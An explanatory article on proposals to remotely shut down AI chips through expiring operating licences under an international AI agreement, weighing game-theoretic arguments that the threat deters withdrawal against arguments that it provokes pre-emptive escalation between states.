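# Whether the threat of remotely shutting down AI chips deters withdrawal from an AI agreement or provokes escalation

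## How remote shutdown of AI chips would work in an international agreement

Remote shutdown of AI chips, the processors specialised for training or running AI models, is a proposed way of holding states to an international agreement on artificial intelligence. A state's chips would keep working only while other parties to the agreement continued to authorise them. A state that left would stop receiving authorisations and lose much of its compute, the computing capacity it can use for AI.

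No state has deployed such a system, and people who have studied the idea disagree about what it would do. Some compare it to an exchange of hostages, in which each side gives the other control over something it values so that both can trust the promises made. They think the threat would keep states in the agreement. Others think it would push states to get rid of the chips, cheat in secret, or even use force before a shutdown. A third group wants chips that can prove what they are doing but that nobody abroad can switch off, because they think such an agreement would hold better.

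### Why the agreements are about chips

An agreement to limit AI has to limit something that outsiders can find and count. Trained models and algorithms are hard to limit because files and ideas spread easily. Compute is easier to limit, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons. Compute is detectable, because large training runs need physical sites that draw a great deal of power. It is excludable, because governments can use export controls and licensing to keep advanced chips from a buyer. It is also quantifiable, because the number of arithmetic operations in a training run gives a rough measure of what the resulting model can do.

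The concentration of chip production also makes it easier to build controls into the hardware during manufacturing. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide produced chips below 14 nanometres, and three firms dominated advanced production: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Building in controls would become harder if production became less concentrated, and Ansari thinks the opportunity to do so is already shrinking.

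*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) calls compute the "main intervention point" for any halt to dangerous AI work. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. MIRI's full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Parties would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would start below the level of models already in use when the draft appeared. Parties would also locate existing AI chips, track new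 ones from the factory, and monitor how owners use them.

Compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's capability because, as algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model. The MIRI draft therefore restricts some research as well as chips.

### Withdrawal and covert violation

A state withdraws from an agreement by announcing that it is leaving, normally with the notice that the agreement requires. It can also stop complying in secret while formally remaining a party, which is a covert violation.

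Arms control treaties have long allowed withdrawal. Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give all other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and say what the events are. The 1972 *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, which restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, had a nearly identical clause with six months' notice. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States used this clause when President George W. Bush notified Russia on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

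*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) surveys existing exit clauses and finds withdrawal notice periods as long as two years, in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It recommends four months for an AI agreement because the fastest frontier data center so far was built in about that time. A party that gave notice when a rival outside the agreement broke ground would then be free to respond by the time the rival's site was ready. Scher and colleagues call for twelve months, which would give the remaining parties much longer to prepare but also keep a worried state bound by the agreement that much longer.

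A country can also stay in an agreement and violate it covertly. The Biological Weapons Convention allows withdrawal with three months' notice, and Finke notes that no party has ever withdrawn. But Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted that his country had violated the convention while a party to it.

If a country announces its withdrawal, the other parties could stop authorising its chips the same day. They can respond to a covert violation only after they find it, which depends on how well they can detect hidden chips.

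Under most treaties, a state that withdraws faces largely diplomatic losses. Finke expects the same of an AI agreement without hardware controls, in which the great powers would be "bound by only minor material factors" and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Remote shutdown is meant to make the losses from withdrawal large, material and quick. Finke describes a more hopeful case in which the signatories hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can stop its use by withholding them.

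### The operating licence

The central device is the operating licence, a cryptographically signed permission, limited in time or in amount of use, without which a chip stops working. Whoever can sign licences, or refuse to sign them, is the key-holder. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out the most detailed public design for a chip that depends on such licences. Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Every block controls some minor but vital function, such as a piece of addition logic or a switch that routes data left or right. Each block goes through the same cycle:

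1. The chip powers on. The block's stored "usage allowance" starts at zero, and the function it controls does not run.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. The chip sends the nonce out, probably through its owner, to the key-holder.
3. If the key-holder consents, it signs a licence for that particular nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
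5. Every operation that the block permits takes one off the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its function, and the chip as a whole starts to produce faulty results.

The nonce makes each licence valid only once, so an owner cannot save an old one and reuse it. The signature uses public-key cryptography, in which a private key makes signatures and a matching public key can only check them. Manufacturers would wire the public key into the chip. The private key would stay with the key-holder, so the chip would hold no secret that could be used to forge licences.

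Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would need fewer than 400 million. That is less than half a percent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The design uses so many blocks because an owner with physical access may tamper with the hardware, and would have only one lock to defeat if the chip relied on a single block. Petrie's stated goal is to prevent unauthorised use of large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more, rather than to guarantee that nobody could ever unlock one. Petrie treats a state openly working on chips in its own possession as the hardest case.

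The blocks would work the same way whether one government held the private key or several had to sign together, so an agreement could use either arrangement.

### Shutdown by command and shutdown by lapse

Petrie rejects an off-switch that works by command, where the key-holder sends a signal to turn the chip off. The signal would not reliably reach a chip in an unknown location or in a shielded room with no internet connection, and a state that expected the command would have a strong reason to build such rooms.

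Shutdown by lapse avoids this difficulty. The key-holder stops signing new licences, and the chip shuts down when its current allowance runs out. Isolating the chip does not help its owner, because a chip that no signal can reach cannot receive a new licence either. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train if the driver lets go.

The drawback is that the chips stop whenever a new licence fails to arrive, so a cut cable or a lost key would have the same effect as a deliberate refusal. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days, which would give operators time to restore contact, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a fallback. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that chips don't need a permanent connection, because a chip can check its licence entirely offline and renew it when a connection or a physical delivery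 is available. Operators of isolated data centers may still object, because Petrie's scheme needs each chip to send out about ten kilobytes of nonces, and any outgoing channel might also carry other data.

The renewal interval determines how soon chips stop working after the key-holder refuses to renew their licences. For example, if a block permits a billion operations a second (a round figure for illustration), a licence for 605 trillion operations lasts seven days at full load. When the key-holder stops signing licences, a chip that has just been renewed can run for another week, while one due for renewal that afternoon stops that afternoon. In a large fleet with renewals spread evenly over the week, half the chips would have stopped after three and a half days and all of them after seven.

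Those figures assume the chips run at full load. Petrie's counter falls with use, not with time, so an owner who ran the chips at half speed could make a seven-day allowance last fourteen days. The owner would have to keep the chips powered throughout, because the allowance returns to zero each time a chip restarts.

Suppose a state gives three months' notice of withdrawal on 1 March and the key-holder immediately stops signing licences. With seven-day licences, all chips running at full load would stop by 8 March, but the state would remain a party to the agreement, bound by every obligation, until 1 June. With ninety-day licences, the last chips would stop on 30 May, about when the state legally leaves. An agreement with a shutdown clause would therefore have to specify whether key-holders may refuse to sign licences during the notice period. Without that rule, the length of the licence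 would determine how long the state keeps its compute after giving notice.

### Verification, rulesets and discretionary enforcement

Petrie's off-switch can only stop a chip. A more ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), is a secure processor sealed beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. It could prove to outsiders how the owner is using the chip, or limit that use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes three arrangements that states could build on flexHEGs. The arrangements differ considerably in what happens to a state that leaves.

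In a verification-only agreement, a state's chips produce proof of what they are doing, but no other party can block them. The state might show, for example, that it has trained no model above an agreed size. If it stopped complying or stopped supplying proof, its chips would keep running at full power. The other states would retaliate by other means, and would probably stop complying themselves.

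A ruleset agreement builds its limits into the chips. For example, the chips might block any training run above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. Changing the rules requires signatures from all or a large share of a set of approvers, which Aarne and Petrie expect to be major states or blocs. A government that announced its withdrawal would still own chips that enforced the old rules. It could escape those rules only gradually, by making new chips without the restriction, which would give the other parties time to respond.

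This arrangement also contains a kind of off-switch. To keep everyone on the current rules, each signed update would expire, perhaps after one month in the early years and three months later on. An onboard clock would track the time, so slowing the chip down would not extend the update's life. If no new update arrived in time, the chip would lock down. A single approver who refused to sign could therefore stop every chip in the system, including its own. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a majority of approvers, or even one, should be able to extend the existing rules. Another remedy is a baseline ruleset, a minimum of permitted computing that remains when an update lapses. It might cover small clusters of chips and the running of models already judged safe. Aarne and Petrie think such a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions.

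Discretionary enforcement lets an authority disable particular chips, whatever they are doing. The operating licence is the clearest example. Another is a region lock, which shuts a chip down unless it can show it is close enough to an approved server. These powers have modest uses, such as when a government reports that some of its chips are missing and the other parties suspect a secret data center. Refusing licences to those chips would make the report easier to believe.

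On a large scale, discretionary enforcement becomes a mutual veto, in which each bloc can disable much of the other's compute. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto regularly. They value it as leverage, above all for a state that is behind in AI and wants the leader to slow down or share its technology. States could therefore use the veto to bargain with each other even when none plans to leave the agreement, as well as to punish withdrawal. The dispute over deterrence and escalation is mostly about this arrangement, because a veto lets one party single out another and turn off its data centers, while a ruleset constrains all parties alike. Weaker versions could slow chips down without stopping them.

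### What exists in late 2026

Deployed chips already have some of the parts needed for remote shutdown. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the H100 during manufacture. At start-up, the chip checks that its firmware, the low-level software that runs it, has a valid signature. It can also send a remote party a signed report on its state, and it has counters for operations, memory access and power use. Nvidia built these features for cloud security and debugging. They would be a useful foundation for licensing, but Ansari considers the counters weak against an owner determined to falsify them.

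Location checks are the most developed mechanism. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia gave no start date. The software covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and signal travel times to check whether they are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, that the software can locate chips to within about 20 miles at best.

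The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them, according to the version quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). On-site audits or signals from the chip could meet this requirement. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in mid-November the bill was still being considered for inclusion in the annual defence bill. The US chip industry's association had called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do it. The bill is meant to establish where chips are, which falls well short of the ability to shut them down remotely.

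Ansari's April 2026 survey is the best guide to the rest. On its four-step scale, "requires R&D" means a mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has a clear path to building it.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection of data centers | Currently deployable | Takes many inspectors; not continuous |
| Location checks by software, from signal delay | Near-term | Possible spoofing at scale |
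| Verification by flexHEG | Requires R&D | Physical protection could take years to perfect |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D | Years to design and produce new chips |
| Remote disablement through an unrenewed licence | Requires R&D; politically speculative | States' objections to foreign leverage |
| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative | No prototype; no settled way to manage keys |

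Barnett and colleagues, who want such tools to exist, also gave a low assessment in 2025. They put hardware-enabled controls in their lowest class of readiness, for technologies that lack "even functional prototypes". Intel, though, has sold processors with features that customers unlock by licence, under the name Intel On Demand. Ansari notes that this resembles a RAND proposal in which a chip drops to one percent of its normal performance when its licence expires. Petrie had also proposed a firmware version earlier, which would use the security hardware already in chips. It would be quicker to deploy but easier to defeat.

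Time is the larger problem for the stronger designs. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. If work started at the end of 2026, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, older chips without any such control would keep working, so a shutdown threat would cover only part of a state's compute.

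The diplomacy is less advanced than the engineering. No international agreement in force contains a shutdown clause for AI chips, and there is not yet an agreement limiting frontier AI to which states could add one. In July 2026, Finke described efforts towards such an agreement as "still in very early stages". The MIRI draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, comes closest to a shutdown clause. It raises the option of chip licences that need approval from several countries, which the others would stop giving if a state withdrew. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

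American politicians debated a domestic kind of "kill switch" during 2026. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a bill covering models that cost $100 million or more to train. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to throttle or shut down a model that is causing harm, with fines of up to $20 million a day. *AI Kill Switches*, a CSET guide (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji et al., November 2026), shows that such a switch could act at many levels, from blocking a single network address to cutting off a whole data center. Both a domestic switch and a treaty shutdown may leave a rack of chips without power or permission to run. But the bill would give a government power over companies under its own law, whereas the treaty proposals would give other countries at least part of the power to stop a country's chips.

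## The case that a shutdown threat keeps states in the agreement

Under an agreement to limit AI, each state relies on a rival's promise. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, Vance said he did not know, partly because China might carry on. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, use his answer to show why two rivals can both want an agreement and still fail to reach one, because neither can tell whether the other will keep its word. Supporters of remote shutdown think a state can make its promise believable by giving the others the power to take away something it would hate to lose.

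### How giving a hostage can help the giver

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out this reasoning during the Cold War. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) points out that textbooks list both the right to sue and the right to be sued as privileges of a corporation. Nobody wants to be sued, but a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts, because its partners would have no remedy if it broke its word. Because the company can be penalized, it can make promises that others will act on.

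Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to let a prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform the police, but can't make the promise convincing. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could confess to an act that would expose him to blackmail, or commit one in front of the kidnapper. The prisoner benefits from giving the kidnapper this means of hurting him, because it guarantees his silence and so allows the kidnapper to release him safely.

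No court can reliably enforce promises between states, and rulers once exchanged people to secure them. The historian Weikert describes medieval treaty marriages as serving much the same purpose as hostages, "a promise of peace held in the body of a person". Schelling thought the nuclear balance of terror was a modern version of hostage exchange. Each superpower could destroy the other's population, so each in effect held the other's citizens hostage in their own homes.

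AI chips that need operating licences would also be hostages, but they would stay in their owner's data centers and do useful work as long as the key-holders kept signing licences. The threat would be much milder than a nuclear one, since a chip that stops for lack of a licence can start again when a new one arrives.

### How large the hostage has to be

Giving a hostage deters a player from breaking a promise only if the player would lose more by forfeiting the hostage than they would gain by breaking the promise. Raub (2009) models this as a simple game in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*. One player decides whether to trust another, who then either honours or abuses that trust. The trusted player receives R for honouring it and a larger amount, T, for abusing it. Without a hostage, a self-interested player would abuse the trust. The other player foresees this and refuses to deal, which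 leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

Now suppose the trusted player can first post a hostage that is worth K to them, and that they lose only if they abuse the trust. Abusing it now brings T − K, so honouring it is the better choice whenever

K > T − R.

In an AI agreement, R is what a state gets by staying in, T is what it would get by leaving with all its compute intact, and K is the value of the compute that the other members could switch off. For illustration, let R be 10, T be 16, and the state's whole stock of compute be worth 15. Leaving would bring an extra 6, so K must be more than 6 to deter it. If every chip needed a licence, K would be 15, which is ample. If only some chips needed one, the threat would work once they made up more than 40 percent of the stock's value.

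Chips with full controls are unlikely to be widespread before the 2030s, so states would need other reasons to stay in an agreement signed before then.

Chips have an advantage over traditional hostages because losing them also reduces the reward for breaking the agreement. A medieval lord who broke a treaty might lose a son, but he kept his army. A state that leaves an AI agreement to race ahead needs the compute that a shutdown would take away. In the example, a state that lost half its chips would lose 7.5 and would also have trouble gaining the extra 6 that made leaving attractive. The real threshold could therefore be lower than 40 percent.

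Willingness to post a hostage may also signal good faith. Raub notes that an employee who buys a house near a new job makes it harder to quit, and may also reveal that no better offer is in view. Similarly, a government that planned to leave an AI agreement within a year or two would be reluctant to fill its data centers with chips that others could stop, so a government's readiness to install them would be some evidence that it intends to stay. The evidence would be weaker if the government might have a secret stock of unlicensed chips, because losing the declared ones would then matter less to it.

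Raub also criticizes the simple game for implying that people should be willing to post hostages of any size, since they expect to keep their promises and so never lose the hostages. In reality, people set limits. Contracts that make employees repay training costs if they quit early usually cover only part of the cost. Accidents are a good reason for such limits, since an employee may leave because of illness, and a state's licences may lapse because of a broken link or a mistaken accusation. A sensible hostage would outweigh the gain from leaving by some margin but would not include every chip a country depends on.

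Aarne and Petrie suggest that a veto could apply to the chips used for AI research and development. Chips that run existing systems, particularly critical ones, would keep working under a baseline ruleset that barred them from research. This would threaten the state's ability to build new AI without endangering the services its population uses. The approach depends on chips being able to distinguish research from running existing systems.

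### Whether the holder would want to seize it

Someone who gives a hostage to back a promise also has to worry that the holder will invent a breach as an excuse to keep it. The economist Oliver Williamson brought this problem into the study of business contracts, where one firm often makes an investment that would lose much of its value if its partner walked away. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson 1983) treats hostages as a way for both firms to protect the relationship. In its model, a good hostage is worth a lot to the giver, who then has a strong reason to keep the promise, and little to the holder, who then has no reason to invent a breach. A cash deposit is a poor hostage by this standard because the holder can spend it.

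Disabled chips seem to make good hostages, because the key-holder cannot sell them or run its own models on them while they sit idle in another country. But this also means they cannot compensate for the damage done by a broken promise, as Raub's discussion indicates a hostage with some value to its holder can.

The comparison with business partners is weaker when states compete for power. A supplier rarely profits from ruining its customer, but a government may think crippling a rival's AI industry is worth a great deal in itself. That government would then have a motive to stop signing licences even if the rival had complied.

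Supporters of an exchange answer that each side should control the licences that the other's chips need to run. A government that shut down a compliant rival would expect to lose its own compute in return, which would remove much of the benefit. The rival could respond even after its data centers were shut down, because refusing to sign a licence takes no computing power. Schelling argued that the balance of terror works as an exchange of hostages only if neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back. An exchange of chip licences could meet a similar condition as long as neither side had found a way to run its chips without the other's licence.

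Even with equal numbers of chips, a country whose economy depended heavily on AI would suffer more from a mutual shutdown than one that used its chips mainly for research, and could be easier to intimidate. Negotiators would have to compare what each side stood to lose.

Schelling also pointed out that a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court as a hostage may be unable to prove that he does not secretly dislike her. During the Anarchy, a civil war in twelfth-century England, King Stephen held the young William Marshal as a hostage for his father's conduct, but the father defied him anyway. According to The History Jar's *Medieval hostages* (2022), Stephen came close to hanging the boy but did not carry out the threat, apparently out of kindness.

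Outsiders can estimate the value of a state's chips because chips have market prices and large data centers use visible amounts of power. The main uncertainty is how much other compute the state has, which inspectors and intelligence agencies would have to determine.

### Why staying has to be safe

A threat to punish those who leave is useless if those who stay may suffer the same punishment. Schelling shows this with a small game in which a threat works only when a promise accompanies it. The table applies his payoffs to a state deciding whether to leave an AI agreement. In each cell, the state's payoff comes first and the key-holders' second.

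| | Key-holders keep signing | Key-holders stop signing |
|---|---|---|
| State stays | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| State leaves | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |

Without a threat, the state would leave and get 5, because the key-holders would then prefer to keep signing. Shutting the state down would lower their own payoff from 2 to 1. If the key-holders could commit themselves to shutting down any state that leaves, leaving would bring the state only 1. But if the state stayed, the key-holders could raise their own payoff from 4 to 5 by shutting it down anyway, which would leave the state with 0. The state would therefore still do better by leaving.

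The threat works only if the key-holders can also commit to signing licences for a state that stays in the agreement. The state then compares a payoff of 4 for staying with 1 for leaving, and stays. Supporters therefore need a believable threat, but they equally need a believable assurance that complying states will not be penalised. An exchange of hostages can provide some of that assurance, and requiring several governments to agree before anyone's licences stop could provide more.

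States could also make staying more rewarding. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest that states that agree not to develop the most advanced models might receive subsidised access to them. In Raub's terms, this would raise R and reduce the gain from leaving, so a smaller hostage would be enough. If sharing AI's benefits raised R from 10 to 13 in the earlier example, the hostage would need to be worth only 3 instead of 6.

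### The mutual veto

The mutual veto, which lets blocs disable one another's compute, is the fullest exchange of this kind. Aarne and Petrie list it among seven ways to keep AI from upsetting the balance of power, which also include limits on model size, shared access to the best models, and a joint international project to build them. They present the veto as a possibility without recommending it.

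If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, and countries that fell behind might never catch up. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state that is strong militarily but weak in AI would feel pressure to use force before it lost its military advantage. The veto would give that state a peaceful source of leverage. They describe it as a "less explosive" variant of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects.

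A lagging state would have good reason to stay in such an agreement, because if it left, it could lose its own compute and would put at risk its best source of influence over the leader. The leader's reasons for joining are less obvious, since it would expose its main advantage to a rival. Schelling argues that a country close to having an overwhelming surprise-attack weapon may benefit from renouncing it, if it can do so believably, because an enemy might otherwise attack in desperation before the weapon is ready. A leader in AI could likewise decide to trade some of its lead for protection against attack.

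This will not persuade a leading state that expects to win safely. Aarne and Petrie call balance-of-power guarantees a "big ask" and think leading states would much prefer to offer narrower promises, such as not undermining other countries' nuclear deterrents. They also think lagging states should be wary of these narrower promises, because by the time an unforeseen threat appeared, the leader might be so far ahead that the others had little left to bargain with.

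A more limited veto could apply only to training runs that push AI beyond its current level, or to large new deployments. The leader would risk less by accepting it, because its existing services would continue. It would be harder to build, though, since chips or inspectors would have to distinguish these projects from others.

### Why a slower exit could reassure everyone

Jointly signed rules could also keep states in an agreement without anyone singling out a state for shutdown, because a state that withdraws is left with chips that still enforce the rules. Replacing those chips could take a long time. Aarne and Petrie note that no country has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and they suggest that states could deliberately spread production so that no country or bloc could make such chips alone. A state that wanted to leave would then have to build much of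 a chip industry first, which would give the other parties warning.

A verification-only agreement gives less warning. Its members keep large stocks of unrestricted compute, which they could use for dangerous work immediately if the agreement collapsed. Aarne and Petrie call this a "compute overhang" and warn that it could lead to a very rapid race.

The delay matters even to governments that do not want to leave. A state may break an agreement because it expects a rival to break it first and fears being left behind. If no state can gain much in the first few weeks, each government can wait to see what the others do without falling far behind. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse add that penalties imposed after a violation may be worthless when the harm is catastrophic, so they want chips that can block a violation before it happens.

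How much this matters depends on how quickly a state could gain from breaking the rules. Aarne and Petrie find that binding rules would have the clearest advantage if a short burst of forbidden activity could bring decisive power before anyone responded. With nearly real-time verification, the activity might have to succeed within hours, which they did not think was particularly plausible in April 2025.

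Aarne and Petrie also see a serious danger. One state might secretly discover how to free its own chips from the controls, then refuse to sign any update that would fix the flaw, while every other state remained bound. The rules meant to slow down open withdrawal would then also delay the response to cheating. They therefore lean towards verification-only agreements as more stable, provided that verification addresses the risks that led to the agreement.

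### Shutdown and sabotage compared

Without an agreement, sabotage is a state's main option for stopping a rival's AI project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) assesses sabotage against seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing on earlier research on military threats. MIRI applied these conditions only to sabotage. The last column below extends them to a threat to shut down the chips of a state that withdraws.

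| Condition | Sabotage, as MIRI sees it | Shutdown on withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| The unwanted act must cross the red line | Doubtful | Met for open withdrawal only |
| Others can monitor the red line | Very difficult | Met for open withdrawal only |
| States can communicate the line clearly | Difficult | Met if the treaty defines it |
| The ability to act is credible | Doubtful | Stronger, but only for licensed chips |
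| The will to act is credible | Doubtful for open attacks | Probably stronger |
| The penalty outweighs the gain | Doubtful | Depends on the share of licensed chips |
| The target responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain | No clear improvement |

The largest advantage of a shutdown threat over MAIM is its red line, the act that triggers the threatened response. Dan Hendrycks, who proposed MAIM with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research as an example of a red line. MIRI objects that a country could approach this point in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. Even developers find it hard to predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know less. Once the research was fully automated, there might be little time left to respond.

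Withdrawal from a treaty is much easier to recognise, because the departing state sends the other parties a formal notice. The treaty could also name acts that count as withdrawal, such as expelling inspectors. MIRI recommends moving red lines to an earlier and more visible stage, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. A licensing system could support this.

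But a state that secretly trained a forbidden model would give no notice, and other states would face many of the monitoring problems that weaken the threat of sabotage. The case for shutdown as a strong deterrent therefore applies only to open withdrawal.

Shutting down chips remotely could also be more effective than sabotage. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges, as an example of the limits of cyberattacks. The worm probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. AI developers can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy, and their hardware may be spread across many sites and owners. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects but never stopped them.

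An expired licence affects every chip that depends on it, including chips that the key-holders cannot find. The parties could also show that the system works by letting the licences of a few test chips lapse, whereas a government that demonstrated a cyberweapon would risk teaching its rival how to defend against it. Neither advantage applies to older chips without licences or to chips whose owners have defeated the lock.

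Key-holders might also be more willing to shut down chips than to attack a data center, because an attack is an act of force that could start a war, while a shutdown only requires them to stop signing. Schelling similarly observes that it is easier to evict tenants by cutting off the utilities than by threatening to throw them out. But key-holders under a mutual veto might hesitate because they would expect to lose compute of their own.

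MIRI distinguishes between deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that an act will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that the consequences would outweigh the gains even if the act succeeded. Analysts often consider credible denial more stable and less likely to lead to escalation. A shutdown of research chips would be mostly denial, because the withdrawing state could no longer do the work it left the agreement to do. A shutdown that also stopped ordinary commercial services would add a large element of punishment, which gives supporters another reason to prefer a narrow veto.

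The threat of a delay or a shutdown may not outweigh the gains that a government might expect from superintelligent AI. MIRI doubts that a delay would deter a country that hoped for lasting global dominance. A shutdown would be a much stronger form of denial, because it could deprive the country of most of its compute for as long as the others refused to sign licenses for its chips. But if the country had enough unlicensed chips to continue, it might still decide that the gains were worth the penalty.

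The checklist's last condition is that the target weighs costs and benefits, and a shutdown threat does not obviously make that more likely. MIRI points out that uncertainty about AI could make leaders cautious or lead them to assume the worst and gamble. Domestic politics and pressure from companies could also push them either way.

### Whether a one-sided hostage is only coercion

The arguments so far are strongest when each side holds something that belongs to the other. If only the United States could shut down the chips it exported, buyers would be exposed to American pressure, while the United States would give up nothing. Williamson distinguishes credible commitments, which are reciprocal acts that protect a relationship, from credible threats, which are one-sided attempts to gain an advantage. This arrangement looks much more like a threat.

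One reply is that leverage does not by itself turn an agreement into extortion, because bargaining normally involves some power over the other party. Schelling observes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that in diplomacy "each party somewhat controls what the other wants". He also thought that a hostage from one side could be useful when a symmetrical exchange was impossible, because one believable promise might be better than none. It could be especially useful if the stronger side gave it. A leading AI power that let others stop its most advanced training runs would reassure weaker states, and it would be hard to call that coercion by the leader.

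The reply is less convincing when the weaker state gives the hostage, and what that state receives in return then becomes important. Raub's employees accept a penalty for quitting early because the employer pays for their training. A country might reasonably accept foreign control over some chips in exchange for access to advanced models, a vote on the rules, and protection against arbitrary shutdown. Its consent would mean little, though, unless it also had a tolerable alternative to signing.

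King John took William Marshal's two eldest sons as hostages after he began to distrust their father. The History Jar suggests this may be why the younger William Marshal later joined the barons who fought the king. Demanding hostages can create the disloyalty it is meant to prevent. Similarly, a state that felt forced to accept foreign-controlled chips might spend its time in the agreement preparing to do without them.

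## The case that a shutdown threat provokes escalation

A government whose data centers need foreign signatures to keep running has to plan for those signatures being withheld. Critics of remote shutdown think this planning could itself cause a crisis. Two governments might end up fighting even if both prefer the agreement to a fight and neither has reckless leaders. Each might worry that the other will shut it down first, or one might expect to be much weaker once its chips have stopped.

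### The fear of a first shutdown

Suppose an armed householder finds an armed burglar downstairs. Neither wants to shoot, but the householder might shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar might shoot because he expects the householder to think that. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) investigated whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into attacking in this way, turning a small initial chance of attack into a large one.

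In Schelling's main example, each side gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 if it attacks alone, −0.5 if only the other side attacks, and 0 if both do. Both sides therefore do best if neither attacks. Schelling then adds a known chance, P, that the other side will attack without good reason, perhaps through irrationality or a mistake.

Under a mutual veto, the attack would be a refusal to sign the other bloc's licences. If a bloc sees a 20 percent chance that the other will refuse, waiting is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 and refusing first is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the bloc waits. At 60 percent, waiting is worth 0.1 and refusing first is worth 0.2, so the bloc does better to refuse first. The other bloc can do the same calculation, which gives it a reason to refuse even earlier.

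The tipping point depends on how much a first move gains. If attacking alone is worth h and suffering a lone attack is worth −h, holding back is the better choice as long as

P < 1 − h.

When h is 0.5, only a suspicion above 50 percent upsets the peace. When h is 0.9, anything above 10 percent does.

Schelling looked for a gradual spiral of fear and did not find one. If both sides know the chances of an attack, either those chances are too low to justify attacking first, and both can see that, or they are high enough that an attack becomes certain. Fear builds step by step only when people act from nervousness instead of calculation. A mutual veto between calculating governments could therefore hold peacefully for years and then fail suddenly after a modest change in what one side suspected.

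A bloc that refused first might gain some advantage from timing, even though the other could refuse in return a minute later. Suppose two blocs have equal fleets and seven-day licences, and one gets its whole fleet renewed on Monday morning before refusing to sign for the other. Its own chips would run at full load until the following Monday. If the other bloc's renewals were spread evenly over the week, half of its chips would have stopped by Thursday evening. Over the week, the first bloc would have twice as much compute. That would hardly decide a long race to build better AI, but it might help with a cyberattack or military operation that was ready to go. A hidden stock of unlicensed chips would give the first mover a much larger and longer advantage.

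In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) compares states in this position to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believably promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings often help rivals cooperate, but not the gunslingers, because whoever loses the first round is dead. A bloc that loses its compute, however, survives, can retaliate, and can restart its chips when new licences arrive. The gunslingers are therefore a poor comparison unless a short interruption could make a state permanently lose its place in AI.

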